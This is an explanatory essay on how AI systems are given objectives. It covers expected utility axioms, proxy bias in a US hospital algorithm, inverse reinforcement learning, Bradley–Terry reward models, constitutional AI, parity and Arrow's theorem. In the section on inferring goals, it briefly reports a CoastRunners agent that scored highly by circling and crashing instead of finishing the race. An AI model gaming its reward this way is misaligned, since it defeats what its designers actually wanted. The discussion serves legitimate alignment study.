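The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known argument for expected utility in the 1940s. They considered a person's preferences among lotteries, which yield outcomes with stated probabilities, and proposed conditions, or axioms, that those preferences should satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory gives four:

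- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If she likes Y at least as much as X, and Z at least as much as Y, she likes Z at least as much as X.
- *Continuity.* If Y ranks between X and Z, there is some lottery between X and Z that she finds exactly as good as Y.
- *Independence.* If she likes Y at least as much as X, she still does when both come with the same probability and the same alternative prize. A 30 per cent chance of Y and otherwise Z is at least as good to her as a 30 per cent chance of X and otherwise Z.

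The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Her preferences determine this function except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

The continuity axiom also gives a way to measure utility. An interviewer could ask an official what chance of saving 240 people, with nobody saved otherwise, would be as good as saving 100 for certain. An answer of 42 per cent would fit utilities that rise in proportion to the number of lives saved, while 65 per cent would fit utilities that rise with the square root of that number.

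People dispute every axiom. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump", in which a person who prefers Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z will pay a little for each swap and end up where she started, but poorer. Continuity seems wrong to people who think they would never risk their lives for $10, yet they would probably cross a street to pick up a $10 note. Some advocates of precaution in climate policy still reject continuity for catastrophes. Completeness fails if a person can't compare some options.

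The economist Maurice Allais produced the most famous case against independence. Suppose one ticket is drawn from 100. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. But many of the same people prefer 33 tickets that pay $2,500 to 34 that pay $2,400 when all the other tickets pay nothing. The two choices differ only in 66 tickets, which pay $2,400 under both options in the first choice and nothing under both in the second. Independence requires people to ignore those tickets, since they pay the same whichever option one picks. Defenders of these preferences say that winning nothing is worse when one has turned down a sure $2,400.

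Even someone who accepts all four axioms learns little from them about which programme to fund. All three rows of the table satisfy them, and so would the preferences of an official who wanted as many people as possible to die. The theorem takes preferences as given and constructs utilities that match them, so it can't supply an evaluation to a person or machine that lacks one.

It also doesn't show that the utilities are real features of a person's mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, several philosophers object that one can also represent the same person as having different degrees of belief and failing to maximise expected utility. The objection applies equally to the utility functions that researchers have fitted to language models' answers. Finally, different people's utilities aren't on a common scale. Two villagers may rank every possible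 programme identically even though one would find the worst disappointing and the other unbearable. To add up their utilities, an authority has to make a further assumption about how a point on one villager's scale compares with a point on the other's.

### Facts and evaluations

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be without explaining how the second follow from the first. For example, "B saves more people on average than A or C" does not entail "the authority ought to fund B". That conclusion needs another premise, such as "the authority ought to save as many people as it can on average".

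Facts about people's values don't by themselves determine which values a decision should be based on. A system might survey the region and find that 70 per cent of residents would give extra weight to the worst-off. Using that result to set the weight requires assuming that the authority ought to follow the majority, and someone who believes that minorities have rights against the majority may disagree.

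But Hume's point is about what follows logically, so it doesn't rule out truths about what is better or people's ability to learn them. Claims about electrons don't follow logically from instrument readings either, and physicists still learn about electrons by looking for the theory that best explains the readings. Moral realists, who believe there are evaluative facts, can say something similar about goodness. Richard Boyd argued in the 1980s that goodness is a natural property like health, made up of things that meet human needs and tend to support one another. He thought people discover what belongs to it through experience.

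The philosopher John Broome similarly interprets utility as a measure of how objectively good an outcome is. He suggests that one outcome is better than another exactly when a rational person would prefer it. "Rational" must mean more than obeying the four axioms, since all three rows of the table satisfy those. If Broome is right, a weight of 1.6 for the worst-off can be correct or mistaken. A system might then learn the correct weight from arguments, history and people's accounts of their lives, much as it learns medicine.

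It is hard to check what the system has learned. If an estimate of how well a vaccine works is wrong, deaths will eventually reveal the error. It is much less clear what anyone would see go wrong if the authority used a weight of 1.6 and the correct weight were 1.3. Realists can reply that people have corrected serious moral errors, such as the acceptance of slavery, partly through argument and partly by learning what slavery did to enslaved people. Their opponents may answer that those arguments worked by appealing to values people already held. If realism is true, a system might discover an evaluation, but it would still need a way to tell what is better from what people merely believe is better.

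Philosophers also disagree about whether believing that something is good is enough to make anyone want it. David Lewis used expected utility theory to argue that a person whose desires had to match her beliefs about goodness would become incoherent as those beliefs changed. Several philosophers have since proposed versions of the idea that avoid his argument, and others think his proof rests on a false assumption. For a machine, this is partly an engineering question, because its designers can make its ranking of options depend on its estimates of what is good.

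### When the inputs are out of reach

The economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that real people and organisations can't do the calculation the theory requires, because they don't know all their options and the consequences are too many to work out. If the authority must assign one of three programmes to each of 50 villages, there are 3⁵⁰ possible plans, or about 7 × 10²³. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need over 20 million years. The computer could find the best programme for each village separately if the villages had no effect on one another, but they may share doctors, and patients travel between them. Modern search methods can often find good plans without checking every one, though they can't always prove that no better plan exists.

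Simon's alternative was to "satisfice", which means setting a standard for what is good enough and taking the first option that meets it. If the authority's standard is to save at least 90 people for certain, it can stop when it reaches A. This takes far less computing, but somebody still has to make an evaluation to set the standard. The order of the search can also decide the result. With a standard of 75 people for certain, the authority would fund A or C depending on which it considered first.

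A related approach is to work out how wrong the estimates could be before an option stops being good enough. If the standard is 90 lives on average, B meets it as long as the vaccine's chance is at least 0.375, and A meets it whatever the chance is.

Hayek was concerned with knowledge that people already have but a planner does not. Much of it is about the circumstances of a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half-empty. He argued that statistics can't convey this to the planner, because they group together things that differ in ways that matter for the decision. In the health example, a nurse may know that the road to a clinic floods every March. Hayek's argument applies to evaluations as well as facts, because people also know how much things matter to them. He writes of "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". The villagers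 might care more about having a midwife than about any of the three programmes.

His solution was to leave decisions to the people on the spot and let prices give them the other information they need. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without having to know why. Prices are a poor guide for the health authority, though, because villagers who can't pay for treatment have little effect on its price, however ill they are.

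Language models weaken part of Hayek's argument. A model can read thousands of letters or interview every household, so the information it receives doesn't have to be statistical. But these methods miss what nobody has put into words, and a family's needs may change the week after the interview. People may also exaggerate their needs if they know money depends on their answers. Alternatively, the system could divide the money among the villages and let each village decide how to spend its share. The system would then need to know less about the villagers' priorities, but it would still need a standard for dividing the money.

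### Duties and rights

Many people think that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best outcome. Suppose the authority could save more lives by lying to volunteers about the vaccine's risks. One way to account for the wrongness of lying is to include the lie in the description of the outcome, as "240 people saved, and the authority lied", and give that outcome a lower utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory points out that such a description can cover whatever matters morally, including who lied.

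A finite penalty works less well for absolute prohibitions. If a lie subtracts 1,000 points from an option's score and each life saved adds one, the authority should lie whenever doing so would save more than 1,000 extra people. Someone who believes that it must never lie will reject any finite penalty. The obvious alternative is to give the duty not to lie strict priority, comparing options first by whether they break it and only then by their scores.

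Strict priority causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. Nearly every vaccine has a tiny chance of killing a healthy person, and so does driving an ambulance. If any such chance breaks a prohibition on killing an innocent person, the authority can do almost nothing. If only chances above one in a thousand count, each act just below that threshold is allowed, but after a thousand independent acts like this, the probability that at least one person has died is about 63 per cent. The entry suggests that theories with absolute prohibitions may only need further development, since any mature ethical theory has to explain how to rank acts under risk.

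Permissions are also hard to express in a rule that picks the highest-scoring option. Most people think that a doctor may go home at the end of her shift, even if staying another hour would do more good. A rule that always selects the best outcome would make her stay every time. To allow her to leave, someone has to give her own interests extra weight or add a limit on how much the authority may demand of her.

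## How a machine is given an objective

Research can supply most of the inputs to a decision, but not the evaluation. Developers can write the evaluation down themselves, infer it from what people do, learn it from people's ratings, or train a model on a document of principles. Many systems combine these methods. Each method replaces what people care about with something a computer can process, which can leave out part of what matters to them.

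### A formula and its proxy

A developer who writes an objective by hand needs a quantity that the computer can measure. Hospital databases, for example, have no column for "need", so the developer picks a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want.

A well-known failure of a proxy comes from American health care in the 2010s. Hospitals ran programmes that gave patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes were expensive, so hospitals used software to find the patients who needed them most. By industry estimates, such software scored about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product, using a large academic hospital's records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

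The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict the cost of their care the following year. It did not use race. The hospital treated the predicted cost as a measure of need. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, care in the following year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But the scores understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, and White patients 3.8. This was because a Black patient's care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of a White patient with the same number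 of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including transport, work and childcare problems that keep poorer patients from seeing a doctor, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

The algorithm passed over Black patients just below the threshold who were sicker than White patients just above it. The researchers simulated swapping such pairs until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

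Cost was a defensible choice because the programme was partly meant to save money, insurers record costs precisely, and sicker people cost more on average. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. The mistake was to treat use of care as a measure of need when some patients had less access to care.

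Obermeyer's team tested how much the choice of target mattered by training three new algorithms in the same way, each to predict something different. The table describes the patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile on each algorithm.

| What the algorithm predicted | Black patients in the group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
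| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three targets are defensible, and the data can't show which is right, because that depends on what the programme is for.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost. Under the old target, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. The new target reduced this difference by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

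According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, two New York state departments told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the algorithm, to stop using it or provide evidence against the study. UnitedHealth welcomed the researchers' "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost", which nobody had disputed. It added that the score was only one of many things meant to guide enrolment, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. The study gives this defence little support, because Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

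In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) banned discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". According to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*, health-care organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools, though it has become less clear how HHS will enforce this. HHS (2026) announced in June that a court had struck down provisions on gender identity in the wider rule, but that the rule's "core protections" remained.

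The new target is still a proxy. A count of chronic conditions gives mild asthma the same weight as kidney failure. It also misses illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed, which are probably more common among people who rarely see one.

### Programs that name their values

Developers can also write values into a program explicitly. In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner examined 57 articles on this approach, called value-based reasoning. In the most common design, the program holds a list of values and a record of whether each action promotes or demotes each one. It resolves conflicts between values using a ranking or a set of weights.

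Suppose the health authority's program lists total health and fairness. The officials record that the screening does most for total health and the mobile clinics do most for fairness. If they rank fairness first, the program selects the clinics. Anyone can confirm that the ranking led to this choice by reversing the order, which changes the recommendation to the screening.

The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon extended this idea to disagreements. In his framework, each argument promotes a value, and an "audience" is a ranking of those values. The argument that screening would save more lives attacks the argument that the clinics would reach people without a doctor. The attack succeeds unless the audience ranks fairness above total health. Two ministers can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a logical error, and the program can show them which values they rank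 differently.

Such a program bases its selection on values, but people have supplied the list, the ranking and the judgement that the clinics promote fairness. Morgan and Wyner report that the most common practical problem is the amount of computing a realistic case would need. Even in a restricted version of Bench-Capon's framework, working out whether an argument is acceptable to at least one possible audience is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Many researchers have tested their designs only on small puzzles, such as a farmer ferrying a dog, a chicken and some seeds across a river.

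Other systems are designed to promote a value but don't represent it. Morgan and Wyner describe a program that allocates school places in a way meant to improve equality, but it contains only conditions such as whether a pupil has a disability. An official reading its rules would have to infer which idea of equality they are meant to promote.

### Inferring goals from conduct

In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers provide a reward function, which scores actions, and the system learns behaviour that earns a high score. But people often find it easier to act on what they want than to write it down, so in inverse reinforcement learning the system starts with someone's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

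Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why developers might prefer to have a system learn a person's goal instead of writing the reward themselves. They mention a system trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course because it had found a way to score highly by crashing round in circles. A system that learns a person's goal, rather than copying her actions, may also be able to pursue that goal in places she has never been, or better than she can.

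In the earlier route planner example, a driver might pay a €6 toll to save 15 minutes. If she compared the two roads correctly, an hour is worth at least €24 to her, and data from more trips would narrow the estimate. But she may not have noticed the free road, or she may always overestimate its traffic. Most methods for inferring preferences from choices rely on the assumption that people choose the best option, or that they make random errors but choose better options more often. Many human errors are systematic, however, and a method that allows only for random errors will count a repeated mistake as a preference.

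A natural remedy is to infer the driver's errors along with her goals. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that her conduct can't determine both. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents her goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her behaviour, or policy, is π:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only π, and many combinations of p and R produce it. Suppose the toll road has the lower total cost for the driver, counting both toll and time, and she takes it. At least three explanations fit:

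| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest total cost | She picks the road that best serves her goal | Takes the toll road |
| The highest total cost | She picks the road that worst serves her goal | Takes the toll road |
| Neither road more than the other | She takes this road whatever her goal is | Takes the toll road |

A driver who takes a quick, cheap route could be a competent planner who wants that route, or a hopeless planner who wants a slow, expensive one. A system that believed the second explanation would try to help her by finding the slowest and most expensive route.

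Every explanation has a reversed twin like this. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each goal as p would treat its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Watching the driver for years would not distinguish the twins, because they predict the same choice on every trip. Using an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann add that, without assumptions about her rationality, no way of acting for her is safe. Whatever the system does, the loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some goal that fits her conduct.

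Most people would reject the second explanation because it is needlessly strange. Scientists similarly prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann define simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner together. By this measure the two explanations are about equally simple, because reversing both the goal and the planner adds little more than two minus signs to the program.

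Some of the simplest explanations of a driver's behaviour are useless. One is that she always wants to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake. A realistic explanation has to include the size of each of her biases in each kind of situation. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. So a preference for simplicity may favour the useless explanation over the realistic one. "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that the useless explanations are among the simplest when written in a reasonable programming language. It argues less formally that realistic explanations are more complex, and presents this as a conjecture.

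Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of Hume's point about "is" and "ought". To infer goals from conduct, a system needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and which choices count as mistakes, and observation alone can't supply these. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann think a few of them might be enough for a system to infer the rest from data.

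It is harmless to assume that the driver would rather not waste money, but other cases are more contentious. Suppose that few villagers visit the authority's mobile clinics. An official who thinks they underestimate their risk of illness will treat the low attendance as a mistake and send reminders. An official who thinks they have better things to do will treat it as a preference and spend the money elsewhere. The attendance figures fit both views, so a system that learned from them would also need an assumption about why villagers stay away, whether one of these or a different one.

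### Learning from ratings

Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by asking people directly which of two replies is better. The reward models used to train language models commonly turn these answers into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, and e is about 2.718. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 per cent. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

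Suppose 100 raters compare a reply that recommends the clinics with one that recommends the screening, and 70 prefer the clinics. The best-fitting gap between the replies' scores is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if 70 raters were certain that fairness comes first and 30 were certain that total health does, or if all 100 were torn and leaned slightly towards the clinics. The gap also doesn't show the raters' reasons. Some may have cared about the villages, while others may have found the reply better written.

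Each comparison also counts the same however much is at stake, so a rater who thinks a reply could kill someone has no more influence than one who mildly dislikes its tone. Raters may be unable to check the medical claims, and the comparisons don't include the villagers' views unless villagers are among the raters.

The formula gives each reply a single score, which limits the patterns of preference it can represent. If raters prefer A to B by three to one and B to C by two to one, it predicts that they will prefer A to C by six to one. But they might prefer C to A, perhaps because a different consideration stands out in each comparison. No set of scores can then fit all three results.

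The formula also assumes that raters choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, an assumption Armstrong and Mindermann criticise in inverse reinforcement learning. This allows for random mistakes but not for bias. If raters tend to be impressed by long or confident replies, the reward model will score such replies higher, as if people valued length and confidence for their own sake.

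These problems can get worse when developers train the language model to earn high scores, usually while limiting how far it can move from its earlier behaviour. The more strongly they train it for high scores, the closer it comes to recommending the clinics every time, although 30 of the 100 raters preferred the screening. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't solve the separate problem of combining conflicting preferences fairly.

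### Training on written principles

With a written set of principles, developers can state reasons that a rater's choice leaves out. In 2022, Anthropic described a way to train on such a document, called "constitutional AI". The document was a short list of principles at the time, and the training had two stages.

In the first stage, the model answers a request that might lead to a harmful reply. The software then prompts it to criticise its answer in light of one randomly chosen principle and to rewrite the answer accordingly. After many rounds, the developers train the model to produce the rewritten answers directly.

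In the second stage, a model judges which of two replies better fits a principle. Its judgements replace human ratings in training a reward model, which still reduces the comparisons to scores. In the 2022 experiments, the model supplied the ratings for harmlessness, while people still supplied those for helpfulness.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution is much longer and gives reasons for most of its guidance. The company says it uses the document at several stages of training, and that the model itself uses it to help write example conversations and rank possible replies. The public can read the document and object to it, which is much harder with thousands of separate ratings.

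But the words still need interpreting. The constitution includes equal and fair treatment among the many things the model should weigh. An official who wants every life to count the same could cite this to support the screening, while one who thinks the villages have had less than their share of care could cite it to support the clinics. The text has no rule for deciding which reading is right, or how many lives saved in the towns would outweigh the unfairness to the villages.

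Under the constitution, a model that meets a gap like this should choose the interpretation that makes the document most coherent, given its text, its authors' stated reasons and their broader intentions. This helps when one reading conflicts with the rest of the document, but here both officials' readings seem to fit.

In training, a model settles such questions whenever it judges which of two replies is fairer. It learned what "fair" means from the text it was trained to predict and from its earlier post-training, including any human ratings. A more detailed document would settle some cases in advance, but it would also bring back the weakness of fixed rules.

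### Preferences as a stand-in for values

These methods rely heavily on preferences, which people reveal through their behavior, state in ratings or leave a model to judge on their behalf. Researchers often describe the result as alignment with human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on the subject and found that most don't define "values" and rely heavily on preferences instead. They argue that this can reduce complex, culturally specific ideas to choices between two options. Morgan and Wyner found that researchers often leave the word undefined even in value-based reasoning, a field about values.

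The review builds on a 2024 critique by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who call the usual approach "preferentist". They argue that preferences lose much of the meaning of the values behind them. Suppose two villagers both prefer the clinics to the screening. One thinks it's unfair that some villages have no doctor, and the other wants treatment for his mother, who lives in one of those villages. If his mother moves to the town, he may switch to the screening, but the first villager will not. A system that recorded only their rankings couldn't predict this, or what either of them would want from next year's budget.

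Morgan and Wyner give a simpler example. Someone may prefer apples to oranges because she cares about taste. A system that knew this could work out what she would think of a pear, but her ranking of apples over oranges doesn't include the reason for it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that expected utility theory allows any consistent preferences, even those of a resident who wants the authority to give an ethnic minority worse care. They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. For a system that advises a health authority, these might include impartiality between districts and a duty to disclose uncertain figures. But people also disagree about standards, and finding out which ones they would accept means asking for their preferences again, this time about rules instead of individual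 replies.

One good argument for using preferences is that researchers can measure them. A developer can hold back some of the ratings, predict them and find out how often the predictions are wrong. It is much harder to design such a test for the claim that a system respects human dignity.

The other argument is that relying on preferences lets people judge their own lives. The economist John Harsanyi called this preference autonomy and held that a person's own wants are the ultimate standard of what is good or bad for her. If developers try to infer a villager's "real" values instead of accepting her stated preference, they may replace her view with their own.

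These two arguments don't always support the same preferences. Harsanyi excluded malicious preferences and relied on what people would want if they had all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully, rather than what they say they want. This excludes the resident's wish for worse care for a minority and corrects the preference of the driver who hasn't noticed the free road. But nobody can observe what people would want under ideal conditions, so developers can't measure the preferences with the best claim to respect.

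The case for following preferences is strongest when people choose for themselves and understand the options, as when a driver decides what her own time is worth. It is weaker when a hired rater compares two replies about how to spend a distant region's health budget. Following the rater's preference respects the rater, but the people in that region have to live with the result. If a model does the rating, the preference may not belong to any person. Ahmed and colleagues warn that as developers replace human raters with models and synthetic data, people may lose other ways to contest the values built into these systems.

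## Choices in which no outcome is best

An AI system could have every relevant fact, a full record of people's preferences and unlimited computing power, and still be unable to identify a best outcome. Sometimes neither of two options is better, but they aren't equally good either. Sometimes the people who share a decision rank the options in ways that no method can combine without some drawback. And sometimes nobody knows which moral theory to use to rank the options.

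### Options on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang calls two options "on a par" if they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls a choice between them a hard choice. Her case starts from the small-improvement argument, which the philosopher Joseph Raz applied to careers in law and music. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, gives a version in which only financial security and artistic pleasure matter:

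1. Neither accounting nor music is the better career for the person choosing. Accounting offers more security and music more pleasure.
2. The same accounting job with an extra $500 a year is better than the original accounting job.
3. The better-paid accounting job is still not better than the career in music.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, and the $500 would settle the matter. It doesn't, so they are not equally good.

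No utility function can represent these judgements. If accounting and music get the same number, the better-paid accounting job must get a higher number than music. If accounting and music get different numbers, the one with the higher number was already better. The person's preferences therefore violate the completeness axiom of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

The argument leaves open whether the careers are comparable at all. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, holds that they can be, and that this matters because nobody can justify choosing one option over another if the two are incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes her example of Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. The example uses a row of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, running from Michelangelo down to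 a hopeless one. Mozart is comparable with the hopeless sculptor because he is clearly more creative. Chang thinks that one small step along the row can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, and "comparable" may be vague in the same way as "heap". Taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet eventually no heap is left.

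Some philosophers think that hard choices only reflect ignorance. When someone can't decide between two careers, they hold that one is better or the two are exactly equal, and the person doesn't know which. Chang responds with a choice between two teas in a workshop draft, *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025). A person is the authority on which tea tastes better to her now, yet she can judge that neither does, and that slightly improving one wouldn't make it taste better than the other. But people are sometimes unsure even of their own tastes, and they know much less about how a career will turn out.

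Others think that "better" is vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, and perhaps no exact salary separates accounting jobs that are better than music from those that aren't. For salaries in the middle of the range, it would be neither true nor false that accounting is better, so step 3 would be indeterminate rather than true. Chang replies that people may settle a vague case by stipulation, such as whether to call an odd-looking vehicle a bus, but that nobody should settle a child's foster placement that way. This doesn't refute the vagueness view, because it may be vague when a patient counts as "dying", and a hospital still wouldn't decide by tossing a coin. Chang could say that the hospital has a separate duty not to be arbitrary, but a foster agency has the same duty.

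What an AI system should do depends on which reading is correct. If people don't know which option is better, the system should look for more evidence. If "better" is vague, someone may choose a more precise standard. If the options are on a par, neither more evidence nor a more precise standard helps, and Chang thinks the system should return the choice to people, who can commit to one option.

### Chang's Parity Framework

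Chang argues in a draft paper that current AI design rests on two mistaken assumptions about values. The first, which she calls "Values Proxy", is that a system can reliably achieve an evaluative end in a wide range of circumstances by pursuing something non-evaluative instead. One of her examples is the hospital algorithm that used cost to measure need. Another is an Amazon recruitment tool that looked for applicants who resembled past hires, most of whom were men, and so marked down CVs that mentioned a women's chess club. The second assumption, "Trichotomy", is that if two options are comparable, either one is better or they are equally good.

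Her alternative, the Parity Framework, would give a system evaluative judgements as its data. For example, a hiring system would work from the judgement that a candidate is productive, not from the name of his school. Developers would build a separate small system for each kind of choice in which the same values matter, so a factory and a university would use different ones. Each system would have four possible outputs, compared with three in current designs. It could recommend the first option, recommend the second, recommend tossing a coin because the two are equal, or report a hard choice.

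In Chang's example, Arun is highly productive but poor at solving problems and not much of a team player. Bing is less productive but creative and excellent with colleagues. The system reports a hard choice to the hiring committee. If the committee commits the firm to productivity, the system raises the importance of productivity just enough to put Arun first, while keeping its other rankings. Among later applicants, Charlie, who is slightly more productive than Delicia, now ranks above her, although the system would previously have reported that choice as hard too. The committee can also "drift", which means hiring Arun for good reasons but without committing the firm to productivity. The system then records the choice but continues to report similar pairs as hard.

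The results depend on which cases come up first. Chang welcomes this because people's values develop in the same way, but Delicia might reasonably complain that she lost because of an earlier choice between two strangers. The remedy for proxies is also incomplete. A manager who judges Arun productive may be biased or may have noticed him more often, so a system that relies on her judgement can still go wrong much as the cost algorithm did.

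Developers have not yet shown that the design works at scale. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project with "toy" models, including a recruitment tool and an app that helps people with personal choices. The philosopher Kit Fine is working on the mathematics, which represents approximate differences in value between options instead of giving each option its own value.

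*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) explains why ordinary optimisers can't detect hard choices. They score each option with a weighted sum, so they always produce a winner or a tie. A system can instead list the Pareto-optimal options, which are those that no other option beats on every count. But an easy choice can also leave more than one option on that list. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, which nobody would find hard even though each option is better in some respect.

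Wang suggests giving a system several scoring functions with slightly different permissible weights, and having it report a hard choice when the functions rank the options differently. In the earlier vaccine example, the vaccine saved 120 people on average, and the clinics saved 80 from the worst-off group. If permissible weights for a worst-off life run from 1.4 to 1.6, the clinics score between 112 and 128, so some functions rank them above the vaccine and others below it. If the clinics saved 82 people, they would score between 114.8 and 131.2, and the rankings would still differ, as the small-improvement argument requires. If the clinics saved 90, they would score at least 126, and every function would rank them above the vaccine.

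However, somebody has to set that range. If the weights ran from 1.55 to 1.6, the original choice would be easy, because the clinics would score at least 124. With this method, people have to judge the limits of the permissible range instead of a single weight, and they may find it easier to agree on those limits.

Language models can readily write that a choice is hard and explain why. Wang does not count this as identifying a hard choice, since the model is only predicting text. An accurate prediction could still be a useful warning, but Wang doubts that developers can get the data to train models to make such predictions. A traveler's booking for Lisbon instead of Barcelona doesn't show whether she preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and then talked herself into a preference.

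### People who disagree

A group can lack a best option even if none of its members finds the choice hard. Suppose three officials at the health authority rank its three programmes like this:

| Official | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Screening | Clinics | Bill fund |
| Egalitarian | Clinics | Bill fund | Screening |
| Communitarian | Bill fund | Screening | Clinics |

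Two of the three officials prefer the screening to the clinics, two prefer the clinics to the bill fund, and two prefer the bill fund to the screening. Whichever programme they choose, a majority would rather have a different one. The French mathematician Condorcet described such majority cycles in 1785. If the officials vote on two programmes and then put the winner against the third, the programme left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting decides the result.

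The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends far beyond majority voting. He considered methods that turn the rankings of two or more people into a group ranking of three or more options. No such method can meet all of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain.* It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Ordering.* The group ranking covers every pair of options and contains no cycles.
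- *Unanimity.* If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- *Independence.* The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks those two, and not on what anyone thinks of Z.
- *No dictator.* There is no one person whose preferences always become the group's.

Each practical method gives up at least one condition or uses more information than rankings contain:

| Method | What it gives up |
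|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | Ordering, because cycles can occur |
| Ranking X above Y only if everyone does | Ordering, because it leaves many pairs unranked |
| Majority vote on a single scale, such as the size of a budget, where people like figures less the further they are from their favourite | Unrestricted domain |
| Counting first choices only | Independence |
| Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking | Independence |
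| Letting the director decide | No dictator |
| Averaging numerical scores | The restriction to rankings, because it also uses how strongly people feel |

Without independence, removing a losing option can change which option wins. Suppose three officials rank the screening first, the clinics second and the bill fund last, while two others rank the clinics first, the bill fund second and the screening last. With two points for first place and one for second, the clinics win with 7 points, ahead of the screening with 6 and the bill fund with 2. If the authority drops the bill fund, the screening beats the clinics by three votes to two.

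Reward models can have the same weakness. If raters compare every pair of replies equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank the replies by total wins, which is also the Borda order. A reward model trained on these five officials' preferences would score the clinics above the screening, although most of the officials prefer the screening. A model trained on the preferences of the three officials in the cycle would give all three programmes the same score, as it would if the officials were all indifferent.

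Giving up independence may do little harm when the list of options is fixed. It matters more when an AI system also proposes the options, because the system could change the winner by adding a programme that nobody would choose.

Averaging avoids Arrow's result, but it requires different people's scores to be on a common scale. An official who gives her favourite 100 and the others 0 has more influence than one who gives hers 60 and the others 40, whether she cares more or just uses the scale differently. Officials may also exaggerate their scores once they see how the method works.

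Arrow's theorem shows that choosing a method for group decisions is partly a value judgement, not that groups can't decide well. MINT's *Paper in AI & Society (2025)* summarises an argument by the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov about crowdsourcing, human ratings and written constitutions. They think that where people reasonably disagree about morality, none of these methods gives an AI system's controversial outputs enough justification or political legitimacy.

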